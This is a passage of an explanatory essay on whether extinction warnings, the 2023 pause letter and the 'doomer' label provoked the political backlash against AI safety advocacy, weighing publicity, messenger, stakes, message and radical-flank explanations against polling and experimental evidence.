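# Extinction warnings, pause calls and the "doomer" label: did the message cause the backlash against AI safety?

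## What is in dispute and how it could be settled

Some researchers, company heads and campaigners believe that artificial intelligence could escape human control and kill everyone. Since 2023 they have warned the public of this through open letters, magazine articles, books and street protests. They now have a large audience and face organised opposition. Critics call them "doomers", a usually hostile label for people who expect an AI catastrophe, and technology investors pay for campaigns against AI rules.

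People who want AI regulated disagree about where this opposition came from. Some think talk of extinction provoked it and a more practical message would have met less resistance. Others think an industry with this much money at stake would have fought any serious attempt at regulation, whatever the message. In the 17 interviews with AI safety specialists in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), four people thought some voices in the field were pushing views too extreme or weird for outsiders. The machine learning researcher David Krueger thought the field was too scared of sentences like "AI might take over", which get attention and state the concern clearly. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and none of the interviewees could point to a measurement that would settle the matter.

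### The years of quiet work

The extinction warning is much older than the public argument about it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, began in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky then decided that the assumption was wrong. According to MIRI (2024), the institute shifted its focus around 2003 to what people now call alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the bestseller *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also warned in public. But most people who worked on the problem full-time chose to talk to other researchers, funders and a few officials instead of the public.

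One reason the AI safety field hoped to work as quietly as possible was fear that attention might set companies or governments racing to build superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (spring 2026). The fear had some basis, since Bostrom's book partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Carrick Flynn, who recruited for Bostrom's institute at Oxford, described a wide consensus against proposing concrete policy too early, because an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. Flynn later noted that he no longer endorsed the post.

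Another reason was distortion. Effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good, supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017), the movement's coordinating body, the Centre for Effective Altruism, explained why it distrusted the mass media. Newspapers had reduced a long argument about careers and donations to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The post also drew on a model by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, in which people who hear of an idea before they are disposed to like it may never support it. Publicity can then attract more supporters this year while lowering the number the idea could ever have. The post was about effective altruism's ideas in general, but it set out a theory of backlash years before the events that people now use it to explain.

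Many thought that nobody would listen. Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) listed the reasons Grace's colleagues gave for not trying to slow the technology. They thought it practically impossible to convince AI professors, "let alone any real fraction of humanity", and that agitation would offend friends at the AI companies, whose goodwill seemed useful. Grace saw a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. In the memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls something similar inside universities, where safety researchers gave their colleagues a sanitised version of the field that left out extinction, and hinted at the rest to see how people reacted.

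Two of these reasons, the fear of a race and the fear of distortion, imply that publicity does damage. The belief that nobody would listen implies only wasted effort, and that belief did not last long.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reportedly had 100 million users within two months. MIRI credits it with much of the public conversation about AI risk that followed. The institute's staff had not expected the public and policymakers to be so receptive, and by the time of MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) their top priority was "broad public communication and policy change". Others felt unprepared. In a 2023 forum discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, one participant recalled that the field's thinkers had sometimes discouraged broad outreach. Another had expected to strengthen the field's demands gradually, as more people were persuaded, and had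 no large ones ready. A third disagreed that the community was unprepared and thought public communication had gone well, citing sympathetic newspaper coverage and British government funding.

ChatGPT ended the public's indifference to AI, but not necessarily to the risk of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through all the landmark warnings of 2023.

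### Five terms

Suppose a company is about to train a new frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, which will write software and work unsupervised for days. A worried critic could say any of the following about the model.

| Term | Meaning | Sample message |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction framing | Presents AI risk mainly as a chance that AI kills all or nearly all humans | "If this system slips out of its makers' control, it could kill everyone on Earth." |
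| Concrete-harm framing | Presents AI risk through harms people can see now, such as lost jobs, injury to children or local data centers | "This system will put the bookkeepers in your town out of work." |
| Security framing | Presents AI risk as a matter of national security, such as hacking, biological weapons or rival states | "A hostile government could use this system to shut down our power grid." |
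| Pause call | A public demand that the training of more powerful AI systems stop for a time or until conditions are met | "The company must stop training this system until outside experts can show that it is safe." |
| p(doom) | A person's stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe | "I put the chance that systems like this one wipe us out at 20 percent." |

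A speaker can describe a danger from AI, demand a pause or quote a p(doom) figure without doing the other two. The extinction statement that hundreds of scientists and executives signed in May 2023 did not include a call for a halt. Two months earlier, in TIME magazine, Yudkowsky had both warned of extinction and called for an indefinite worldwide halt. People can also call for a pause because of concrete harms, as when residents demand a moratorium on data centers. Someone who complains that "doom talk" backfired could therefore mean the danger described, the remedy demanded or the odds quoted, and each would need a different fix.

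### Five kinds of backlash

"Backlash" is just as loose. It covers at least five things, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

- Ridicule is mockery of the warners or their message. Researchers can count mocking labels in news stories, speeches and posts over time, and note who uses them. A joke among investors may never reach a voter.

- Loss of public support shows up when pollsters put the same question to comparable samples before and after a warning. Fear of AI, support for rules and salience (how important people think an issue is compared with others) need separate questions. In surveys that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of people worried about losing control of AI, yet respondents ranked AI low among the problems facing their country.

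- A partisan split is a gap between the parties' supporters on the same question, or between their legislators in recorded votes. If the gap widens over time, partisan coding is under way: people are coming to see the position as belonging to one party. Average support need not fall at all, because one party's voters can warm to a policy as fast as the other's cool.

- Organised lobbying leaves a trail in spending disclosures. By spring 2026 Leading the Future, a network of political committees that AI executives and venture capitalists back, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million, according to Transformer. Sums like these measure how much opponents care. They do not reveal what provoked them.

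- Policy reversal means that a government repeals, vetoes or weakens a measure that the warnings had helped to bring about. The texts and dates are public. The reasons are harder to establish, because officials pick the ones that sound best.

Lobbying is the easiest of these kinds of backlash to misread. Companies rarely spend heavily against a bill that has no chance, so heavy spending may be a sign that the warnings were working. Different kinds of backlash can also move in opposite directions. In the same spring that Leading the Future was reporting its millions of dollars, voters in an NBC News poll rated AI worse, on balance, than ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. That poll result is hard to describe as the public turning against people who warn about AI.

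### Compared with what?

Suppose campaigners warn of extinction in May and an industry lobby forms in August. Anyone who blames the warning is claiming that the lobby would have been weaker, or absent, if the campaigners had done something else. That claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies the alternative, and people in this dispute usually have one of three in mind.

One alternative is no publicity, with the people who warn of extinction keeping to seminars and private briefings. This is the comparison that matters for judging the old preference for quiet. The public would still have discussed AI after ChatGPT, so the realistic alternative is a loud debate in which the people most worried about extinction take no part. Transformer argues that the AI safety field's reticence left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals then filled.

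Most critics of the extinction message seem to be comparing it with a case in which the same people reach the same audience but talk about jobs, children or hackers. That case is very hard to arrange outside an experiment, because the wording affects how much publicity a message gets. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a Guardian journalist whose article on worst-case AI scenarios drew five times as many readers as the companion piece on best cases. Yudkowsky's TIME article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. A milder article might have provoked less hostility only because fewer people read it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction from rogue AI is extremely unlikely. It accepts that discussing the risk draws attention to safety, but warns that so emotive an issue "may backfire".

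People may react differently to an extinction warning depending on whether it comes from a prize-winning scientist, a chief executive with a product to sell, or a protester. MIRI thought public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, were pivotal in 2023, though MIRI had been making much the same argument for years.

A speaker's reputation also affects how a message is received. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT came out. Participants in the 2023 forum discussion disagreed about how much this hurt AI safety. Some doubted that ordinary people connected FTX with the field, while one thought that journalists and officials did, and that the scandal had damaged the credibility of the field's best-placed advocates with insiders. If that is right,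 these advocates would have met some hostility in Washington whatever they said.

### Why a backlash can follow a warning without coming from it

ChatGPT is the most obvious confounder. It frightened people and showed investors how much money there was to make, so warnings and lobbying would have increased together even if neither affected the other.

Some of the hostility also predates the messages now blamed for it. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) objected that Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had attributed the push for AI safety research to "Luddite-induced paranoia". Nobody prominent was demanding a pause then. At a discussion hosted by the same think tank and covered in FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, MIRI's director Nate Soares told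 the audience, "The call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI.' It's not doom." Mild wording did not prevent ridicule in this case, but one think tank is thin evidence, and the episode cannot rule out that harsher wording later made the hostility worse.

Audiences also don't always hear what the speaker said. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) berated CNET and the BBC for turning an open letter about research into a story about apocalypse without quoting any of the researchers who had helped write it. Reporters can supply the extinction framing themselves, and opponents can quote the most alarming sentence because it helps their case. A lobbyist who cites Yudkowsky against a bill might have opposed it anyway on other grounds.

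The same caution applies to evidence in favour of a different message. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. They take this as a sign that harms close to home mobilise people where extinction does not. They may be right, but people may have been responding to news of a death as well as to the kind of harm it represented, and there has been no comparable event to draw attention to extinction risk.

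Much of the argument has not been tested. When a contributor to *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* claimed that small protests by the campaign group PauseAI would seriously undermine later efforts to persuade people, a reader called this a "pretty strong conclusion with no evidence". The contributor responded by asking for evidence that such protests help.

Better evidence exists, but each kind answers only part of the question. Theories of persuasion and of social movements are useful where their predictions differ, for instance on whether a radical group makes its moderate allies look more or less reasonable. Message experiments come closest to the "other words" comparison. Researchers show randomly chosen people different texts, holding the speaker and the amount of publicity fixed, but they measure only how readers respond within minutes, not what a lobbyist or senator does over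 two years. Polls track opinion over those years but cannot show which of many messages changed it. Case histories and records of who used which label, and when, can show that an attack came before the message that supposedly caused it, which rules out that message as the start of the attack.

The best evidence on lobbying and policy reversal is probably what happens to bills and warnings that never mention extinction. If the industry spends as much to fight a child-safety bill as one about catastrophic risk, talk of extinction explains little of its spending. But if the same officials who dismiss talk of human extinction act on a warning about hacking, the choice of message may matter after all, at least for governments.

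## Five explanations of the backlash and what each predicts

People who try to explain the backlash usually blame one of five things: the attention itself, the people who gave the warnings, the money at stake, the wording, or the movement's most extreme members. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they are worth separating because they lead to different advice.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
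|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Opposition grows after any burst of attention, whether the topic is extinction, jobs or hacking | Famous warnings draw no new opponents, or quiet lobbying draws just as many |
| Messenger | The same words meet more hostility from an AI executive or an effective altruist than from an independent scientist | Critics attack speakers without such ties just as hard |
| Stakes | Lobbying grows with the cost of a rule and its chance of passing | Companies ignore a costly bill with mild backers, or fight a cheap one because its backers talk of extinction |
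| Message | The same speaker meets more hostility with extinction framing or a pause call than with milder words | Bills and campaigns that never mention extinction meet equal hostility |
| Radical flank | Support for moderate groups rises or falls when a more extreme group becomes prominent | Support for moderates stays the same however prominent the extreme group is |

### Publicity

One explanation is that the backlash came from the attention the warnings drew, and that their wording hardly mattered. A warning about AI reaches people who had never thought about AI policy, and some of them agree and start to campaign. Investors see that their companies may face restrictions, while politicians take sides on the new issue and their supporters follow them. If this is right, an equally loud campaign about jobs would have caused a similar backlash.

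*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how attention to a danger can grow through repetition. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic. When someone raises an alarm, people who know little about the subject take it as information and repeat it, and others go along despite their doubts to avoid disapproval. Each repetition makes the danger easier to call to mind, so it seems more likely, and still more people repeat the alarm. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade, and they call people who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

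Businesses can be availability entrepreneurs too. Kuran and Sunstein mention corporations that publicised enormous punitive damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits. An industry campaign against "doomers" could spread the same way as the warnings it responds to. Some cascades stay inside one social group, so alarm about AI and alarm about AI regulation could also grow at the same time in groups that rarely talk to each other.

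Some opponents of AI regulation admire the idea. In *Availability Cascades*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it the most important idea he had come across in 20 years, beneath a quotation about politicians who frighten the public with imaginary hobgoblins. But Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, after an AI researcher's resignation post went viral that September, that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Proof that fear of AI spread by repetition would therefore not settle whether AI is dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein mostly examined scares they thought exaggerated, such as the one over toxic waste at Love Canal, but they also counted the struggle for black civil rights as a cascade and thought such campaigns often did good by overcoming "public torpor".

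The theory seems to carry over well to the spread of alarm about AI. It is less useful for explaining opposition, because it does not specify when a loud warning will provoke a loud response.

### The "failed strategy" essay and its critics

The harshest case against raising awareness came from Ben Landau-Taylor, a former community organiser among the rationalists, a movement that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), he argued that people who feared superintelligence had spent two decades persuading ambitious people that it was achievable and supremely powerful, and that some of their listeners set out to build it.

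The essay gives specific examples. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, and co-founded OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist funder, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Landau-Taylor also recalls asking two leading rationalists in 2013 whether their awareness campaign might speed AI up. Both thought this entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk.

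Landau-Taylor expects the same thing to happen in Washington. Once the US government believes that AI is the key to the future, it will fund AI as a military technology, and the same researchers will work on it. He also thinks delay would not help, because American institutions are getting worse at solving hard problems and could be less able to cope in five or ten years, and because the movement has no agreed plan for using the time.

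Very little of this concerns the word "extinction". On Landau-Taylor's account, the damaging part of the message is that AI will be enormously powerful, and a security warning about rival states conveys that at least as well. The history also weakens the case for returning to quiet work, because the links he traces run largely through donors and specialist conferences, and a movement that avoided newspapers would still have had both.

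Critics of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* mostly objected to its argument about delay. On LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, several people replied that they wanted time for technical alignment research, which accumulates whether or not governments improve. One participant doubted that even a hundred years would be enough. Another wrote that most of the policy organisations listed in the essay were working towards transparency from AI companies, more safety research and the groundwork for international agreements, rather than a pause. Others found the forecasting inconsistent, because the essay says that nobody can predict when superintelligence will arrive and then suggests that technology to enhance human intelligence could take centuries.

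A PauseAI organiser argued that a treaty needs a public that understands AI and can make itself heard over industry lobbying, so the work of winning a pause would leave society better prepared. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reply to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* agreed that the movement had achieved the opposite of its goals, but still favoured slowing down because dangerous AI would probably cause smaller disasters first, and a slower pace would leave time to learn from them.

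These answers are good on delay but much weaker on the historical charge, and the PauseAI organiser accepted the essay's outline of the movement's history as generally accurate. It is unclear how much difference the movement made, since companies might have raced to build powerful AI a few years later anyway, once it looked profitable.

### Messenger

Most people cannot check a claim about superintelligence themselves, so they look at who is making it and what that person stands to gain. They discount the warning if the speaker stands to gain money or influence, and they may then distrust anyone who repeats it.

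In *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (Techdirt, 2023), Nirit Weiss-Blatt made this accusation against both Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and campaigners. She argued that when Altman calls AI frightening, the fear advertises his company's product: "The paranoia is the marketing." Campaigners, in her view, have only the panic to sell, and their careers and income depend on it. She pointed out that Musk's foundation supplied 3.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's 4 million euros in 2021.

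Landau-Taylor's essay describes other funding ties. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $10.5 million for AI governance work to the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the US military. RAND's president, a longtime effective altruist, could decide how to spend it. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI citing concerns about alignment. A suspicious reader could easily conclude that one small circle was paying for the warnings, the policy advice and the technology.

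The trouble with this explanation is that a critic who dislikes a message can find a suspect motive for almost any speaker. Weiss-Blatt was as hard on Tristan Harris, best known for criticising social media, as on Yudkowsky, and complained at length that both lacked evidence. That looks more like hostility to their message than to any shared affiliation. A fair test would compare reactions to the same words from different speakers.

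### Stakes

A rule on AI imposes its costs on a few companies, which know they are affected and can organise quickly, while everyone else gets a small benefit each. How much a company should spend fighting the rule depends on what the rule would cost it and how likely the rule is to pass.

Suppose a bill would cost a company $500 million and has a 2 percent chance of becoming law. The expected loss is $10 million, so a lobbying campaign that halves the bill's chances is worth at most $5 million. If the bill's chances rise to 40 percent, the expected loss is $200 million and the same halving is worth $100 million. A $50 million campaign that would have cost far more than it saved is now worth running. The calculation is the same whether the bill's supporters talk about extinction or harm to teenagers.

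A better message could therefore attract more lobbying, because it improves the bill's chances. The message explanation predicts that it would attract less.

Even people who want a different message expect opposition of this kind. Trippenbach and colleagues, who recommend talking about jobs and children, cite research suggesting that elites and institutions largely decide policy when the public does not care much about an issue. They expect the technology lobby to win by default, and compare the new AI super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) with the cryptocurrency industry's successful campaign. They hope public pressure can outweigh the lobby's influence, rather than stop the lobby from campaigning.

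Money explains lobbying better than it explains ridicule. Plenty of the people who mock extinction warnings have nothing invested in AI.

### Message

The explanation that the message caused the backlash has three versions. Reminders of death may make people defensive, frightening people without offering a remedy may make them avoid the subject, and extreme demands may discredit the people who make them.

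Trippenbach and colleagues rely partly on terror management theory, according to which people reminded of their mortality cling to their existing worldview and push the reminder away. They add that people underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of runaway AI progress feel unrealistic, and that people struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

Terror management is probably the weakest part of this argument. In the standard experiment, some participants write about their own death while others write about something like television or dental pain. A few minutes later, researchers measure how strongly they defend their worldview, for instance by how harshly they rate someone who wrote an essay attacking their country. Early results looked strong. But *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pooled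 64 results on whether death reminders make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations. After corrections for selective publication and flexible analysis, the estimates ranged from -0.36 to 0.15.

Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, then reported five studies that failed to reproduce the basic effect. In one, 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly ending, a prompt close to extinction framing. Their responses did not differ significantly from those of people who wrote about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family. One of many follow-up analyses gave weak evidence that people given the extinction prompt rated the anti-American essay more harshly than people who wrote about their own death. The group was small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect, and writing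 privately about extinction is very different from hearing a campaigner discuss it on television. Still, terror management is weak support for the claim that extinction talk repels people.

Research on public health campaigns is more useful. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, the psychologists Janis and Feshbach identified three defensive reactions in 1953: people stop paying attention to a frightening message, turn on the communicator, or avoid and play down the threat. The second reaction fairly describes much of the mockery of "doomers".

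According to a later theory, the extended parallel process model, people who feel threatened will act on the danger if they believe that a recommended action works and that they can take it. If they see no such action, they manage their fear instead, by avoiding the message, rejecting it or minimising the threat (*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, 2026).

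The evidence for fear appeals is mixed even for vaccination, which should be an easy case because the remedy is one appointment. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024), a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine after seeing flipcharts with or without a fear appeal. The wider literature is also split. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* (2022) cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies, with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the benefits of preventing infectious disease were more persuasive than messages about the losses. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) describes a decades-old scholarly dispute, in which the US Centers for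 Disease Control and Prevention supports fear appeals and other organisations oppose them.

AI is a harder case because people can't protect themselves from extinction individually, and the available remedies are political and slow. A pause call supplies a remedy, so the model implies that an extinction warning with a pause call should work better than a bare warning, such as a p(doom) figure quoted on its own. This holds as long as people believe that a pause is possible and that they could help bring it about. If a pause seems impossible to them, the demand may only give them another reason to dismiss the warning.

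The largest relevant experiment was about climate change. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share climate information online, and effort on a tedious number-screening task that paid for real trees.

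Most effects were small. Making climate change feel closer to home raised belief by 2.3%, and writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support by 2.6%. The intervention meant to arouse negative emotions increased sharing the most, by 12.1%, and made even sceptics more willing to share. But it appeared to reduce support for climate policy among people whose initial belief was low to moderate. It also seemed to reduce tree planting, although this may be partly because the intervention took longer and used up participants' patience.

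If people respond to warnings about AI the same way, frightening messages would spread furthest but put off the doubtful people they reach. That would explain why campaigners who judge extinction warnings by readership think they succeed, while those who judge them by new allies think they fail. But the comparison with climate is loose, because average belief in climate change in the experiment was 85.7%, after decades of argument, whereas many people have no firm view yet about AI takeover. The negative-emotion intervention also didn't warn of human extinction.

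### The radical flank effect

A radical flank is a group within a movement whose demands or methods are more extreme than those of its allies. It can help the moderates by making them look reasonable by comparison, or hurt them by making the whole movement look unreasonable.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about a moderate activist group, which did not vary, and a second group whose demands and tactics were either moderate or radical. In the animal rights experiment, the moderate demand was better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, and the radical demand was an end to all human use of animals for food. Moderate activists held marches, while radical ones blocked offices and doused delivery trucks with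 blood. The climate experiment compared a demand for a 15-year phase-out of fossil fuels in cars and heating with a demand to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and peaceful marches with property damage and stone-throwing.

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, which used a different scale. Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment, but they reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, average support for that group was 4.46 when its demands were moderate and 2.53 when they were radical, a bigger drop than radical tactics caused.

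This is the best evidence for the part of the message explanation that concerns demands. It suggests that calling for a worldwide halt to AI development will reduce a group's support but have little effect on support for its moderate allies. The people who warn of extinction are radical mainly in their demands, since their usual methods, such as letters, books and lawful protests, are ordinary.

Other experiments had mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports one study in the UK with 485 people and one in the US with 455. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British study and lowered support for the radicals in the American one. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme tactics, a category that includes inflammatory rhetoric, reduced support for the cause. Simpson and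 colleagues found no loss of support for the wider cause.

Both sides of this argument have counterparts in AI. The essay *Against Doom and Pause AI* argues that pause advocacy adds noise and can make it harder to win better measures, such as safety evaluations and criteria for releasing models. Some moderates have tried to distance themselves from the radical flank. A passage in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the risk of AI takeover at perhaps 1% to 40% and favors many partial remedies over a shutdown. Simpson and colleagues thought such distancing might increase the benefit to moderates.

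They also expected the benefit to shrink, and perhaps reverse, if opponents persuade the public that moderates and radicals are one group. Calling them all "doomers" is an obvious way to do that. The groups' relative size may also matter. *Strength in Weakness*, a study of movements as different as Hamas and the Industrial Workers of the World, argues that flanks tend to help their movements when weak and hurt them when strong. Some of the AI safety movement's most famous members are calling for a halt, so a newcomer may well hear from them before hearing from a moderate.

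## The 2023 pause letter and the extinction statement

The first demand for a halt to reach a mass audience was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose one if the labs could not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

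The signatories of the pause letter wrote that they did not want a pause on AI development in general. Most of their other requests were for ordinary regulation: a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training future systems might become important "at some point", and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

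The letter presented its risks as four questions. The first was "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" The second was about automating away all the jobs, the third about building nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the last about whether to risk losing control of civilisation. So the letter combined a pause call with concrete-harm framing and something close to extinction framing, although it never used the word "extinction". Its first footnote also mixed the two framings, listing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* beside "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues about the harms of large language models, such as bias.

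By May 5 the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and a few researchers at DeepMind. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

Polls that spring found wide public support for a pause, but no leading lab announced one. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. The company released GPT-5 in August 2025. Musk admitted in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to the pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*), and a month later he announced his own AI company.

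### How the letter became a doomsday warning

The first headlines about this mixed letter focused on Musk rather than presenting it as a prophecy of extinction. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, described it in TIME as a request to slow down. Fortune (2023) opened with Musk, Wozniak and the six-month moratorium. Both reports simplified the letter by leaving out most of its requests and many of the concerns it raised, and by putting its most famous signatory first.

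The letter seems to have gained its doomsday reputation after a second, much blunter statement appeared in May. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* described the new statement as an echo of the pause letter. In July, under the subheading "A.I. Armageddon anxiety", Fortune (2023) wrote that many technologists saw AI as a potential source of humanity's downfall, then immediately discussed the March letter. A reader who had missed the original would have taken it for a warning about the end of the world. These are only a few articles, and a proper count of the coverage might show something different.

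### Why people signed

Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked the signatories what they had meant and reported the answers in a course paper, *Why They're Worried*. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early ones from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 of the signatories who replied, and the rest filled in online forms. The respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

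Almost none of these signatories had signed in the hope of getting a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Of two computer scientists who signed, Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

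Signatories of the pause letter signed it to get the attention of developers, regulators or the general public. Some wanted to give developers an excuse to be careful, since a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, would have been content with public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

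The interviewees' own worries were mostly about the present. Most mentioned lost jobs, and several talked about misinformation, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, voice-cloning scams and the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the treatment of outsourced content moderators and called the release of poorly understood systems "just bad engineering". Only a few put extinction first. One of them, the software researcher James Koppel, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind.

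WIRED covered the paper under the headline "Many Who Signed Weren't Actually AI Doomers". The headline is a fair summary of these interviews, but the interviews are weak evidence about the thousands of other signatories. About three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and Struckman and Kupiec mostly describe their findings with words like "many" and "several". The interviews also took place after weeks of public criticism, when signatories had reason to play down the parts of the letter that critics had mocked. Someone who worried about jobs could also worry about extinction. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, talked to the students about propaganda and unreliable chatbots, then signed the extinction statement a few weeks later.

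Hardly any of the signatories interviewed for the study expected a pause to happen. This is a problem because, according to the theory of fear appeals, a frightening message needs a remedy that people believe in. The letter got attention, which is what most of those interviewed wanted, but it gave worried readers little to do.

### Who objected, and to what

The researchers behind "Stochastic Parrots" objected to the letter's framing. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts were concerned about the letter's use of their work. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* covers how Bender and others also attacked what they saw as the letter's longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. They wanted regulation aimed at what AI companies were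 already doing, such as hiding how they built their systems and exploiting workers.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, made a similar complaint. She thought the letter neglected the market power of Google and Microsoft and the threat to creative workers, and that its hypothetical risks distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Researchers have since run experiments to test whether talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms.

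A second group, mostly computer scientists, thought the danger itself was exaggerated. Andrew Ng, the founder of the online school DeepLearning.AI, replied to the May statement in *Existential Risk?*, writing that he respected some of the signatories but wanted a conversation about realistic risks. In July, members of BCS, a British professional body for computing, published a letter that rejected the doomsday predictions and called a pause unrealistic. Fortune reported that the letter's signatories still wanted a code of conduct, international collaboration and strong regulation.

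People who shared the fears expressed in the letter often objected to the pause it called for. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME that six months was far too short. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, who signed, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust each other to keep to it. Bill Gates, who did not sign, doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything.

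The remaining critics distrusted the letter's backers and their motives. The Star's *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023) quoted people who thought the letter advertised AI by exaggerating its power. Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, had obvious business interests. The list of signatories also briefly included false names, which added to the suspicion. The Future of Life Institute (2023) blamed malicious additions made before it was ready to publish widely, and acknowledged that not all the real signatories fully agreed with the letter.

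Many of these critics wanted AI companies regulated. Financial stakes can't explain the hostility of Bender or Myers West, who had no AI profits to protect. They objected to the danger the letter chose to emphasize and, to some extent, to its association with Musk. This is good evidence that the letter's framing lost it some natural allies, but not that the framing caused the later industry lobbying, because these critics and the lobbyists wanted opposite things.

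### Twenty-two words about extinction

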